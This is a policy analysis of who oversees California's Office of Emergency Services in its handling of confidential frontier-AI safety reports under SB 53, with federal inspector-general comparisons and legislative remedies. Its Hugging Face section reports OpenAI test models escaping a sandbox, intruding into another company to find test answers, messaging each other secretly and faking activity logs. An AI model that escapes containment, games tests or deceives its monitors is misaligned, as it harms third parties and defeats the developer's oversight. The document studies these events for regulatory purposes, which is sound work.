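# Oversight gaps at state AI regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services

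## Confidential AI reports to states and what it means to oversee an agency

California requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to send safety reports to a state agency, and New York and Illinois have passed laws to do the same. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A large frontier developer, one that with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the preceding year, must also send Cal OES a periodic summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own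 models in-house. SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, similar material goes to that state's emergency agency and attorney general. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and relies on a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

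Developers must publish some of what these laws require, such as their general safety frameworks, but incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports stay confidential. SB 53 exempts all three from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES may refuse a member of the public who asks for them. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit. The Legislature did so in one sentence in section 6 of SB 53, which says the reports may contain details whose public release could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This fairly narrow reason doesn't include trade secrets, which the act elsewhere requires officials to weigh before passing a report on. It also covers only disclosure to the public, so section 6 gives no reason to withhold the reports from an auditor bound to secrecy or a legislative committee in closed session (a meeting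 from which the law lets it exclude outsiders).

The definition of a critical safety incident matters for what follows. It has four branches:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. "Catastrophic" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from human control.
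- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth requires no death, injury or other harm. A death or a billion-dollar loss tends to reach the newspapers even if a state agency fails to do its job. But when a model deceives its developer inside the company's own systems, the report may be the only outside trace, and then much depends on what the agency does with it.

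### Overseeing companies and overseeing the agency

People who write about "AI oversight" nearly always mean oversight of companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested and SB 53 draws on, argues for a policy of "trust but verify" that would mainly check on developers, through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of developers from 2028. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, and the attorney general must sue to impose them.

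Oversight of the agency, the subject here, is separate from the agency's oversight of developers. Suppose a developer reports on time that one of its models has deceived its monitors, and an official at Cal OES files the report unread. The developer has complied with the law, but Cal OES has violated SB 53, which requires it to review developers' incident reports. The act sets no penalty for the agency's failure and assigns nobody to check for it. From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it *has reviewed*. Read literally, that duty does not cover the unread report.

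In July 2025, the bill sent critical incident reports to the attorney general, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final act instead sends them to Cal OES, an agency in the governor's office, and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, so the agency that holds the reports cannot sue over what is in them.

The Legislature, the state auditor, the attorney general and the courts might also use their own powers to check on Cal OES. The Legislature can ask questions, with help from the Legislative Analyst's Office, its nonpartisan adviser on budgets and policy. The state auditor, who works outside the agencies being audited, examines state bodies, usually one audit at a time. A federal law could also preempt, or override, the state's law and so change who holds the reports.

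### Four tests for an overseer

What any of these bodies could do about the unread report depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can it see the documents?
2. Can it act on its own initiative?
3. Is it independent of the agency's chief?
4. Can it tell anyone what it found?

Public auditors have long asked for much the same things. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, issued by INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit offices, lists unrestricted access to information, full discretion in their work, security of tenure for the head of the office, and freedom to decide what to publish and when.

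Access depends on whether the overseer has a right to the documents or must rely on officials to share them. Under SB 53, Cal OES or the attorney general "may" transmit incident and employee reports to the Legislature, which permits disclosure without requiring it. An overseer who depends on that permission will see the files that officials are comfortable showing, and an agency is unlikely to volunteer the ones it has neglected.

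An oversight body's ability to investigate without waiting for a complaint matters more with secret files than with ordinary government business. When a state agency loses a benefit claim, the claimant notices and complains, and a court or legislator takes up the matter. With an incident report, Cal OES and the developer may be the only ones who know it exists, so a body that can act only on complaints may never receive one.

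The case for independent oversight goes back to the 1970s, when congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976 and extended the model to other agencies two years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) quotes a Senate committee that saw an "inherent conflict of interest" when auditors work under the person whose programs they audit. In practice, an overseer's independence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them and who sets their budget. The director of Cal OES serves under the governor, so an overseer whom the governor could dismiss would be only partly independent of the director.

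Disclosing an auditor's findings is different from disclosing the confidential documents behind them. Publishing a developer's account of how its model evaded monitoring might do real damage, but a finding such as "Cal OES left nine incident reports unread for six months" would give nothing away to an attacker. An overseer bound by all of the agency's secrecy rules can still be useful, so long as it can report its conclusions to someone with the power to act on them.

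### The federal yardstick

The federal government has handled secret files for much longer than states have handled AI reports, and its arrangements give some idea of what strong oversight looks like.

An inspector general is a standing, independent official who investigates and audits a particular agency or group of agencies. The federal government has 70 inspectors general established by statute, and most get their powers from *Title 5* of the United States Code. Section 406 gives them timely access to all of an agency's records about its programs. This right overrides any other law, including general secrecy rules, unless Congress has expressly named the inspector general in limiting access. Inspectors general also choose their own investigations, and an agency head can block one only in some cases involving national security. They may not publish what the law keeps secret, but when an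 inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days.

The inspector general model has proved weakest on independence. Of the 70 inspectors general, 35 are appointed by the heads of the entities they review. The president can remove most of the others, though the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a substantive reason. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general without that notice, according to the Congressional Research Service; CBS News put the number at 17. A federal judge found that he had plainly broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and removed them again. The Congressional Research Service also describes persistent vacancies since then and political appointees in management posts at some inspectors' offices. It cites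 an early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service in which the output of some offices fell sharply. A state that copied the federal statute word for word would get excellent provisions on access, but its chief executive could still dismiss the overseer.

The House and Senate intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session. Federal law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities. They choose their own inquiries, and Congress, not an agency, chooses their members. A president who plans to remove the CIA's inspector general must give advance notice, which goes only to these committees. But for the most sensitive covert operations, the president may at first inform only eight congressional leaders. And a committee that wants to publish classified material over the president's objection must take the matter to its full chamber.

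The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, hears government applications to conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. It sits in secret, usually with no opposing party. Its judges have life tenure, which makes them strongly independent, but they rely mostly on what government lawyers present. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the underlying files, reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The court had granted all of those applications, and it publicly rebuked the FBI soon after the report.

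### The dispute over secrecy

An agency whose files nobody else reads is probably most likely to fail through neglect. Reviewing incident reports takes money and skilled people. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running a mandatory reporting program for cyber incidents, and reviewing the reports, would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Cal OES should receive only a tiny fraction as many reports, but it still needs staff who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. Because the reports are confidential, it also loses the help of citizens, journalists and academics, who, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, are often the first to notice harm from a technology.

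Favoritism would be harder to spot. SB 53 has large frontier developers submit risk summaries every three months by default, but lets them choose another "reasonable" schedule. If Cal OES accepted a yearly schedule from one company and pressed another to report every quarter, no outsider could compare the two. An official could also tip off a rival about an unpublished incident or trade shares on it, and a governor's staff could use a damaging report to pressure a company in an unrelated dispute. These examples are hypothetical, but confidentiality would conceal this kind of conduct.

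Still, leaks are a serious concern. A detailed account of how a model got past its developer's controls could help someone else get past them. Bommasani and colleagues would make general information about risks public but handle specific vulnerabilities carefully, first warning those who can fix them. They also see little danger in companies giving officials commercially sensitive material, provided the government can show that it keeps the material secure. Each additional office that holds copies makes that harder, because it is one more place to break into, but someone outside the agency presumably has to confirm that the agency's own security is adequate.

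Developers may also be less than candid in their reports. SB 53 requires little more than the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers can choose whether to say more, and a company lawyer who expects several offices to handle the report will be tempted to write the minimum. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions as a warning, and suggest safe harbors or other incentives to report. They also describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

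This evidence supports confidentiality in general better than it supports keeping overseers out. The vaccine example shows that some reports are never made even when the law requires them, but not that an extra official reader is the cause. In aviation, pilots have most reason to fear the regulator that can suspend their licenses, which justifies putting NASA between them but is a poor argument against auditing NASA. Whether developers would tell Cal OES less if an auditor could inspect its files is an open empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how the auditor reads them. The Illinois General Assembly has faced a similar problem with the private auditors who will examine developers. Its rules allow a company to make auditors read documents on its premises and to restrict note-taking, copying and removal. A state could apply the same rules to its own auditor at the agency's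 offices, so that the auditor could read the files without creating another set of copies.

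## What California's Office of Emergency Services receives, decides and releases

A confidential AI report begins when a company decides that it has something to report. What happens next depends on sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the Legislature added through SB 53. The word "shall" in these sections creates a duty, and an overseer can ask whether the responsible party fulfilled it. It is much harder to fault an official for a bad choice where the text uses "may", because the law leaves that choice open.

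| Step | Who acts | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it | Frontier developer | Duty |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Frontier developer | Duty |
| Amend a report when new information turns up | Frontier developer | Choice |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default | Large frontier developer | Duty, but the developer may set another reasonable schedule |
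| Set up channels for incident reports and summaries | Cal OES | Duty |
| Review incident reports from developers | Cal OES | Duty |
| Review incident reports from the public | Cal OES | Choice |
| Review internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES | No provision either way |
| Limit access to internal-use reports to people who need to know | Cal OES | Duty |
| Pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies | Cal OES or the attorney general | Choice |
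| Weigh trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when passing reports on | Cal OES or the attorney general | Duty |
| Give a report to someone who files a public records request | Cal OES | No duty: the reports are exempt |
| Send the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized report, from January 1, 2027 | Cal OES | Duty |

### Reporting an incident

Under the 24-hour rule, the urgent report goes to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which might be Cal OES, a county sheriff or the FBI. If it does not go to Cal OES, the office could learn of the most dangerous kind of incident only two weeks later, from the ordinary report.

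SB 53 also does not define "discovering". A company can spend weeks working out what its model did and why, and its lawyers could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it has established that the event meets every part of the definition. An official who wanted to enforce the deadline would presumably answer that the reporting period starts once the company knows the basic facts.

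The reporting form requires four items: the date, the reasons, the short statement and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs, interview a developer's staff or inspect its systems, so the agency's review may consist only of reading what the company chose to write. The act sets no deadline for that review and requires no written conclusion, so an official could arguably satisfy it by reading the report briefly and closing the file.

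Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES takes both kinds of report through a secure portal, which it describes on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But it has no duty to open reports from the public, which presumably includes victims. If a company found an AI agent in its servers and sent Cal OES a detailed account, possibly a better one than the developer's, the agency could lawfully leave it unread.

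### The internal-use risk summaries

The summaries that large developers send about their in-house use of models are subject to the least scrutiny of any documents in the scheme. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but no clause requires anyone to read the summaries. The clause on passing documents to the Legislature and others lists incident reports and employee reports, but not the summaries. The yearly report covers only incidents. Cal OES could therefore receive four summaries a year from every large developer, store them securely without reading them, and still comply with the act.

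The sharing clause omits the summaries, and it is unclear whether this forbids Cal OES to pass them on. One argument is that the Legislature knew about the summaries but listed only the other two kinds of document, so it must have meant to keep the summaries inside the agency. Another is that the clause only confirms a power to share that state agencies generally have. The second reading seems a little strained, because elsewhere the act requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports related to internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know". Still, the act does not specify whose personnel, and an auditor examining how Cal OES handles the summaries could claim to need them as much as anyone. The same wording may also cover incident reports that involve internal use, in which case Cal OES would have to guard such a report closely while remaining free to send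 it to the Legislature.

This secrecy was added to the bill late. An earlier version would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy Committee, amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES. Large developers must still publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, so the public mainly loses information about models that only the developer uses. But those are often the newest and most capable models, and they can do harm before anyone outside the company has heard of them.

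Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told legislators in August 2026 that the summaries would help the state's cybersecurity center spot risk patterns that "threat actors may seek to exploit". His testimony is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a joint hearing with the Assembly's cybersecurity committee. This use is sensible, but it focuses on cybersecurity. SB 53 also addresses models that get around their own developer's oversight, which may involve no threat actor.

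### The first yearly report

Cal OES had not issued its first yearly report by early December 2026, but the report was not due until January 1, 2027. That date comes from the state's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The register's entry for this report, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

The anonymized report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53, so if there were only one or two incidents in a year, almost any detail could identify the company, and Cal OES would have good grounds for giving hardly any details.

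A report of zero incidents would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that no incidents occurred, that developers failed to report them, or that Cal OES reads the definition narrowly and told developers they need not report. The act does not require Cal OES to include figures that would help distinguish these cases, such as how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall below the threshold, and how long it spent on each. Cal OES could include them voluntarily, since a count of rejected reports would be unlikely to endanger anyone. The attorney general will produce a separate report on what covered employees have disclosed.

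The number of reports submitted through the portal is still unknown. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any had come in. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He gave no figure, and she did not press him for one.

### Why an emergency office has the job

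SB 53 contains no direct explanation of why the reports go to Cal OES. The closest is a legislative finding that prompt reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, and responding to dangers is an emergency office's job. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the AI reporting portal and shares threat intelligence with federal, local and private bodies. If a model were attacking a water system, the center would already have contacts for the people who needed to know.

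This reasoning works best for an incident in progress. An ordinary report may arrive 15 days after discovery, when there may be little left to respond to. The work is then closer to a regulator's: deciding whether the developer's account is complete, whether the event meets the legal definition and whether similar events are becoming more common. The July 2025 version of the bill gave incident reports to the attorney general, whose lawyers do more of this kind of work. The attorney general would also have published the yearly summary under that version, according to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*.

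Moving the reports to an office under the governor was one of several changes the Legislature made after July. According to the September analysis, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million, from the $100 million that the Assembly Privacy Committee had proposed in July. Because the amendments were so extensive, the bill went back to the committee on September 11, 2025. Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). That left little time to ask who would oversee the office receiving the reports.

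AI reports are a tiny part of Cal OES's work. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave the agency $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for grants and disaster funding, and much of the rest was for emergency management and public safety communications, including the 9-1-1 system. The agenda's overview of the agency has no separate figure for SB 53, and the agenda lists "Implementation of Legislation" at Cal OES among the items the subcommittee did not plan to discuss. Christina Curry was the agency's acting director and was due to speak for it.

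In August, seven months after the law took effect, Snow told legislators that the cybersecurity center was still writing standard operating procedures for AI reports and had begun briefing developers on their obligations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, counts the sorting of incident information by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, a member of the report's writing group, has since joined Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who knows the subject. Two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. The state and the companies are recruiting from the same small group of specialists, and state employees who read a company's reports may later work for that company.

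### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21.

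Snow called this and similar cases the first publicly confirmed ones in which frontier models autonomously compromised the live systems of uninvolved businesses. He also said that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but he did not go through the definition. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is true, but whether this incident was reportable depends on the four branches of the definition.

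The first branch, which concerns access to a model's weights, does not apply because it requires an injury and none has come to light. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident" that also counts weight theft that damages property. The difference would not matter here, because developers' reporting duties depend on the narrower definition and OpenAI's models were the intruders.

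The second branch, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, fits this type of incident more closely. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, as well as models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the harm falls short of the required scale. Intangible property counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so stolen data might qualify, but a fall in a company's share price does not. On the more natural reading, a risk materializes only when the feared event happens, and nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion. One could still argue that a smaller harm is enough if the risk behind it was catastrophic.

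The third branch requires both loss of control of a model and death or injury. The Hugging Face case involved no death or injury, so it falls outside the branch whether or not OpenAI lost control of its models. Most people would say that it did, though John Lindsay, who represented the company at the August hearing, said more cautiously that loss of control has technical and legal meanings. Without the death or injury requirement, the case would probably have qualified.

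The fourth branch, deception, does not require an injury, and whether it applies is much less obvious. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on is deception in any ordinary sense, but the definition also requires that the agents did it to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Someone would have to determine from OpenAI's own records whether that was their purpose or whether they had some narrower reason connected with the test.

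The law's exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED suggests when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the fourth branch and covers deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Cal OES might answer that a company that switches off safeguards and tells its models to hack should expect them to attack whatever controls they meet, including its own. That argument is reasonable, but it stretches the law's wording and would excuse a good deal of deception simply because a test was running.

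The final element is probably the hardest to meet. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase. The case for reporting is that the agents combined concealment, escape and a real attack on a business, which few people outside the field would have expected a year earlier. Similar agents loose in a hospital network or a power company could do far more damage. But Lindsay testified that the incident needed unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards and a highly persistent model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents were also seeking test answers, which is far from causing 50 deaths. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the incident meets the fourth branch.

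After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and that Claude had not broken out of anything. On her account, Claude did not deceive its developer, so the fourth branch clearly does not apply. Deception of the developer is the one feature that might make OpenAI's case reportable, and a state official who treated the two companies' cases alike would miss it. One of Anthropic's models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages reports about non-frontier models.

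Cal OES's public statements do not show that it considered all this, though it may have done so and reached a defensible answer. Snow testified on August 10, before METR's report came out late that month, and the agency's later statement, as Mission Local quotes it, is about cybersecurity incidents in general. Legislators also had little help in spotting the problem. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception.

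### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI's proposed wording fits the Hugging Face case well and would not require a death or a billion-dollar loss.

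OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and its motives in 2026 were probably mixed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a chief executive, Darren Kimura, who pointed out that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI described its new safeguards as expensive and said they had delayed its research. A rule can suit OpenAI and still be a good one, and the company knew better than anyone in Sacramento what the existing definition had failed to cover.

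A spokesperson for the governor's office told Mission Local that in SB 53 Newsom had signed a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. This review does not cover "critical safety incident", the term that determines which events developers must report. Cal OES cannot easily widen that definition itself, because the only regulations the act expressly lets it write concern federal rules that could stand in for California's. Legislators would have to make the change, as several proposals in 2026 sought to do.

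A wider definition would bring in more reports without removing the need for judgment. Under the present arrangement, the developer and then Cal OES would still have to decide, for example, whether an agent's conduct "could" have compromised confidential information.

### Who could have reviewed the state's reading

OpenAI had the first chance to classify the event. When Bauer-Kahan raised SB 53's thresholds at the August hearing, Lindsay said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation. The hearing took place 20 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the event, so if the event was reportable and OpenAI had discovered it by the day of the disclosure, the 15-day reporting deadline had already passed. On the next panel, Snow told legislators that the event fell below the threshold, although OpenAI had not yet classified it.

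SB 53 does not require Cal OES to give written reasons for such a conclusion, and it provides no way to appeal. Hugging Face could have filed its own report as a member of the public, but Cal OES could have declined to review it. The outside researchers, METR and Redwood Research, knew far more about the agents' behavior than the public did, but they worked on OpenAI's terms. They examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Neither group had any role in deciding what California law required.

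Attorney General Rob Bonta could disagree with Cal OES and sue OpenAI for failing to report. He opened an investigation in September and then served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena seeks details of model security and risks, and may give him better evidence than Cal OES had. But he is investigating OpenAI, and could finish without forming a view of how Cal OES applied the definition.

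A private lawsuit is even less likely to settle the point. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the intrusion in a California court on September 29, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The group sued under the state's computer-access law, so a judge could decide the case without interpreting SB 53.

The Assembly came closest to a review, because it could question a Cal OES official in person. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that its thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. But when she questioned Snow, she listed the tests as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage, and asked whether they gave the state enough information. He said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. Neither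 of them mentioned deception, and she accepted his premise that the event fell below the thresholds. If Cal OES keeps to that reading, it can leave the Hugging Face case out of its first yearly report, which has to cover only critical safety incidents.

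## What the California Legislature and its analyst can see

California's legislators wrote SB 53 but receive very little of the information collected under it. The Assembly's background paper for its August 2026 hearing based its account of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on the companies' own posts and a Politico article, according to its footnotes, and cited nothing from Cal OES. At the hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators were "being informed post incident", according to CalMatters.

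Ziosi and others describe the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Legislators will have to write much of that policy, but most of the evidence goes to Cal OES and doesn't reach them.

### What arrives without a request

Under SB 53, the Legislature will receive three yearly reports, beginning around January 1, 2027: anonymized reports from Cal OES and the attorney general, and the Department of Technology's recommendations on who must report. All three go through the state's ordinary procedure for agency reports, and the Legislature lists those reports on a public website, so legislators will probably learn nothing from them that the public couldn't.

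The incident report may also go to legislators who know little about AI. The Assembly's chief clerk sends each agency report to one or more committees, according to the California Legislature's *Appendix to Assembly Journal* (2026). In May 2026 a report on Cal OES's internal controls went to the Committee on Emergency Management, while a Department of Technology report on information security went to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which has held the AI hearings. The privacy committee's web page, *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, describes its oversight of the Department of Technology but does not mention Cal OES.

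The emergency management committees are more used to problems like natural disasters. In March 2025, they met with the audit committee to revisit a state audit of how well California protects vulnerable people in such disasters, according to CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Audit* (2025). The audit was by then more than four years old. The clerk could send the AI report to both the privacy and emergency management committees without a new rule, since a forestry report went to two committees in May.

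Cal OES may miss its deadline for the AI report. According to a California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a 2026 bill about post-disaster reviews, 23 of the agency's reviews were still in progress, and the oldest dated from 2017. But a disaster review takes far more work than the AI report, which is a few pages of anonymized incident data. California's register has a column for the AI report's filing date, so anyone will be able to see if it is late.

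Legislators see anything more specific only if Cal OES or the attorney general chooses to send it. Neither is required to tell the Legislature that a report exists, so no legislator would know to ask for one that Cal OES had left unread.

### Subpoenas

Under the Government Code, the presiding officer of either house of the Legislature or the chair of a committee can sign a subpoena for an agency's files, and the house can hold in contempt a witness who defies it. In practice, a chair who wants to subpoena the governor's emergency office will also need the support of the house's leaders.

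A subpoena could cover whole categories of documents, so legislators would not need to know about a particular report. A committee could demand every incident report since January 2026, and records showing when staff opened each one and what they decided, which would quickly reveal any report left unread.

The SB 53 clause under which officials "may" transmit reports to the Legislature probably covers voluntary sharing and does not affect the subpoena power, though Cal OES might argue that it gives officials the choice. Under section 5 of the act, its duties add to those in other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, and obeying a subpoena is one of those other duties. The exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't help Cal OES, because a legislative subpoena is not a public records request. A subpoena might also reach the internal-use risk summaries, which the sharing clause leaves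 out, although Cal OES would certainly cite its duty to restrict them to people with a specific need to know.

Cal OES would have a better argument under the Evidence Code. Section 1040 lets a public body withhold information acquired in confidence if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. The code's privilege rules apply to legislative inquiries as well as trials, and a developer could separately claim a trade secret privilege. If neither side gave way, a judge might have to weigh the Legislature's need for the reports against the danger of releasing them. That danger would look much greater if the committee could discuss the reports only in public, which is a problem in California.

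A committee could also subpoena the developer directly. During California's electricity crisis in 2001, a state Senate committee voted to hold Enron in contempt for withholding documents. Legislators could learn from OpenAI's copy of a report what the company had told the state, but they would still need Cal OES's records to find out how the agency responded.

The California Legislature has investigated a regulator's handling of confidential company files before. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, the state's Department of Insurance examined how insurers had treated their customers' claims. Insurance Commissioner Chuck Quackenbush let several companies settle by paying into foundations instead of paying fines. Cindy Ossias, a lawyer in the department, leaked confidential examination reports to legislative staff. Assembly hearings followed, and Quackenbush resigned in 2000. The Assembly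 was effective once it had the documents, but it got them because Ossias took a serious professional risk. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects employees of AI developers, so a Cal OES official who did what Ossias did would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower laws.

### Budget conditions and confirmation

The Legislature can attach conditions to an agency's money. In the 2025 Budget Act it extended Cal OES's authority to spend on the old 9-1-1 system and added reporting requirements, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. Legislators could similarly use the money for SB 53 to require quarterly figures on how many AI reports Cal OES has received, opened, rejected and closed.

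Legislators would have little leverage to enforce such a condition, however. If Cal OES ignored it, the obvious penalty would be to cut the AI reporting budget, which would leave even fewer people to read the reports. Legislators could cut something the director cares about more, but they are unlikely to put disaster funding at risk over a dispute about paperwork. The governor can also reduce or eliminate individual appropriations, and restoring them takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

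The Senate can also question the governor's choice for director of Cal OES, because the appointment requires its confirmation. An appointee can generally serve for up to a year before the Senate must act. Christina Curry was the acting director in March 2026, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may well choose someone new. Senators could then ask the nominee to promise that staff will read every incident report within a week, or that the agency will explain in writing any decision that an event falls below the threshold.

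Such a promise has no legal force, and senators lose most of their leverage once they have voted. The requirement also applies to the director but not to deputies such as Snow, who would know much more about AI reports than a new nominee.

Legislators could settle many of these questions by amending SB 53. If they changed "may transmit" to "shall transmit", they would no longer depend on Cal OES choosing to share information. The amendment would need the governor's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Legislators would also still need somewhere to discuss what they received.

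### Why a closed hearing is so difficult

California legislative committees mostly cannot question officials about secret files in closed session, as the intelligence committees in Congress can. Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution requires the proceedings of each house and its committees to be open, and it allows closed sessions "solely" for a short list of purposes. The list does not include public safety in general or confidential business information.

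One permitted purpose is to consider the safety and security of legislators, their employees, and the buildings and grounds they use. This might apply if an AI agent had hacked the Capitol's door locks, but it would not cover a committee's review of a report that a model had deceived its developer in San Francisco.

A committee may also meet privately with its lawyers about litigation, including whether to start a case, when public discussion would harm its position. If Cal OES defied a subpoena, members could use such a session to decide whether to go to court. But these sessions are for legal advice, so a committee could hardly use one to question Cal OES about model safety.

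The personnel provision comes closest. It lets a house or committee meet in closed session to consider the appointment, performance or dismissal of a public officer or employee, or to hear complaints or charges against one. If someone complained that a Cal OES official had left a serious report unread for six months, a committee could argue that it was hearing a complaint against a public employee and needed to see the report as evidence. This argument is plausible based on the wording alone, because the provision isn't limited to complaints against the Legislature's own employees.

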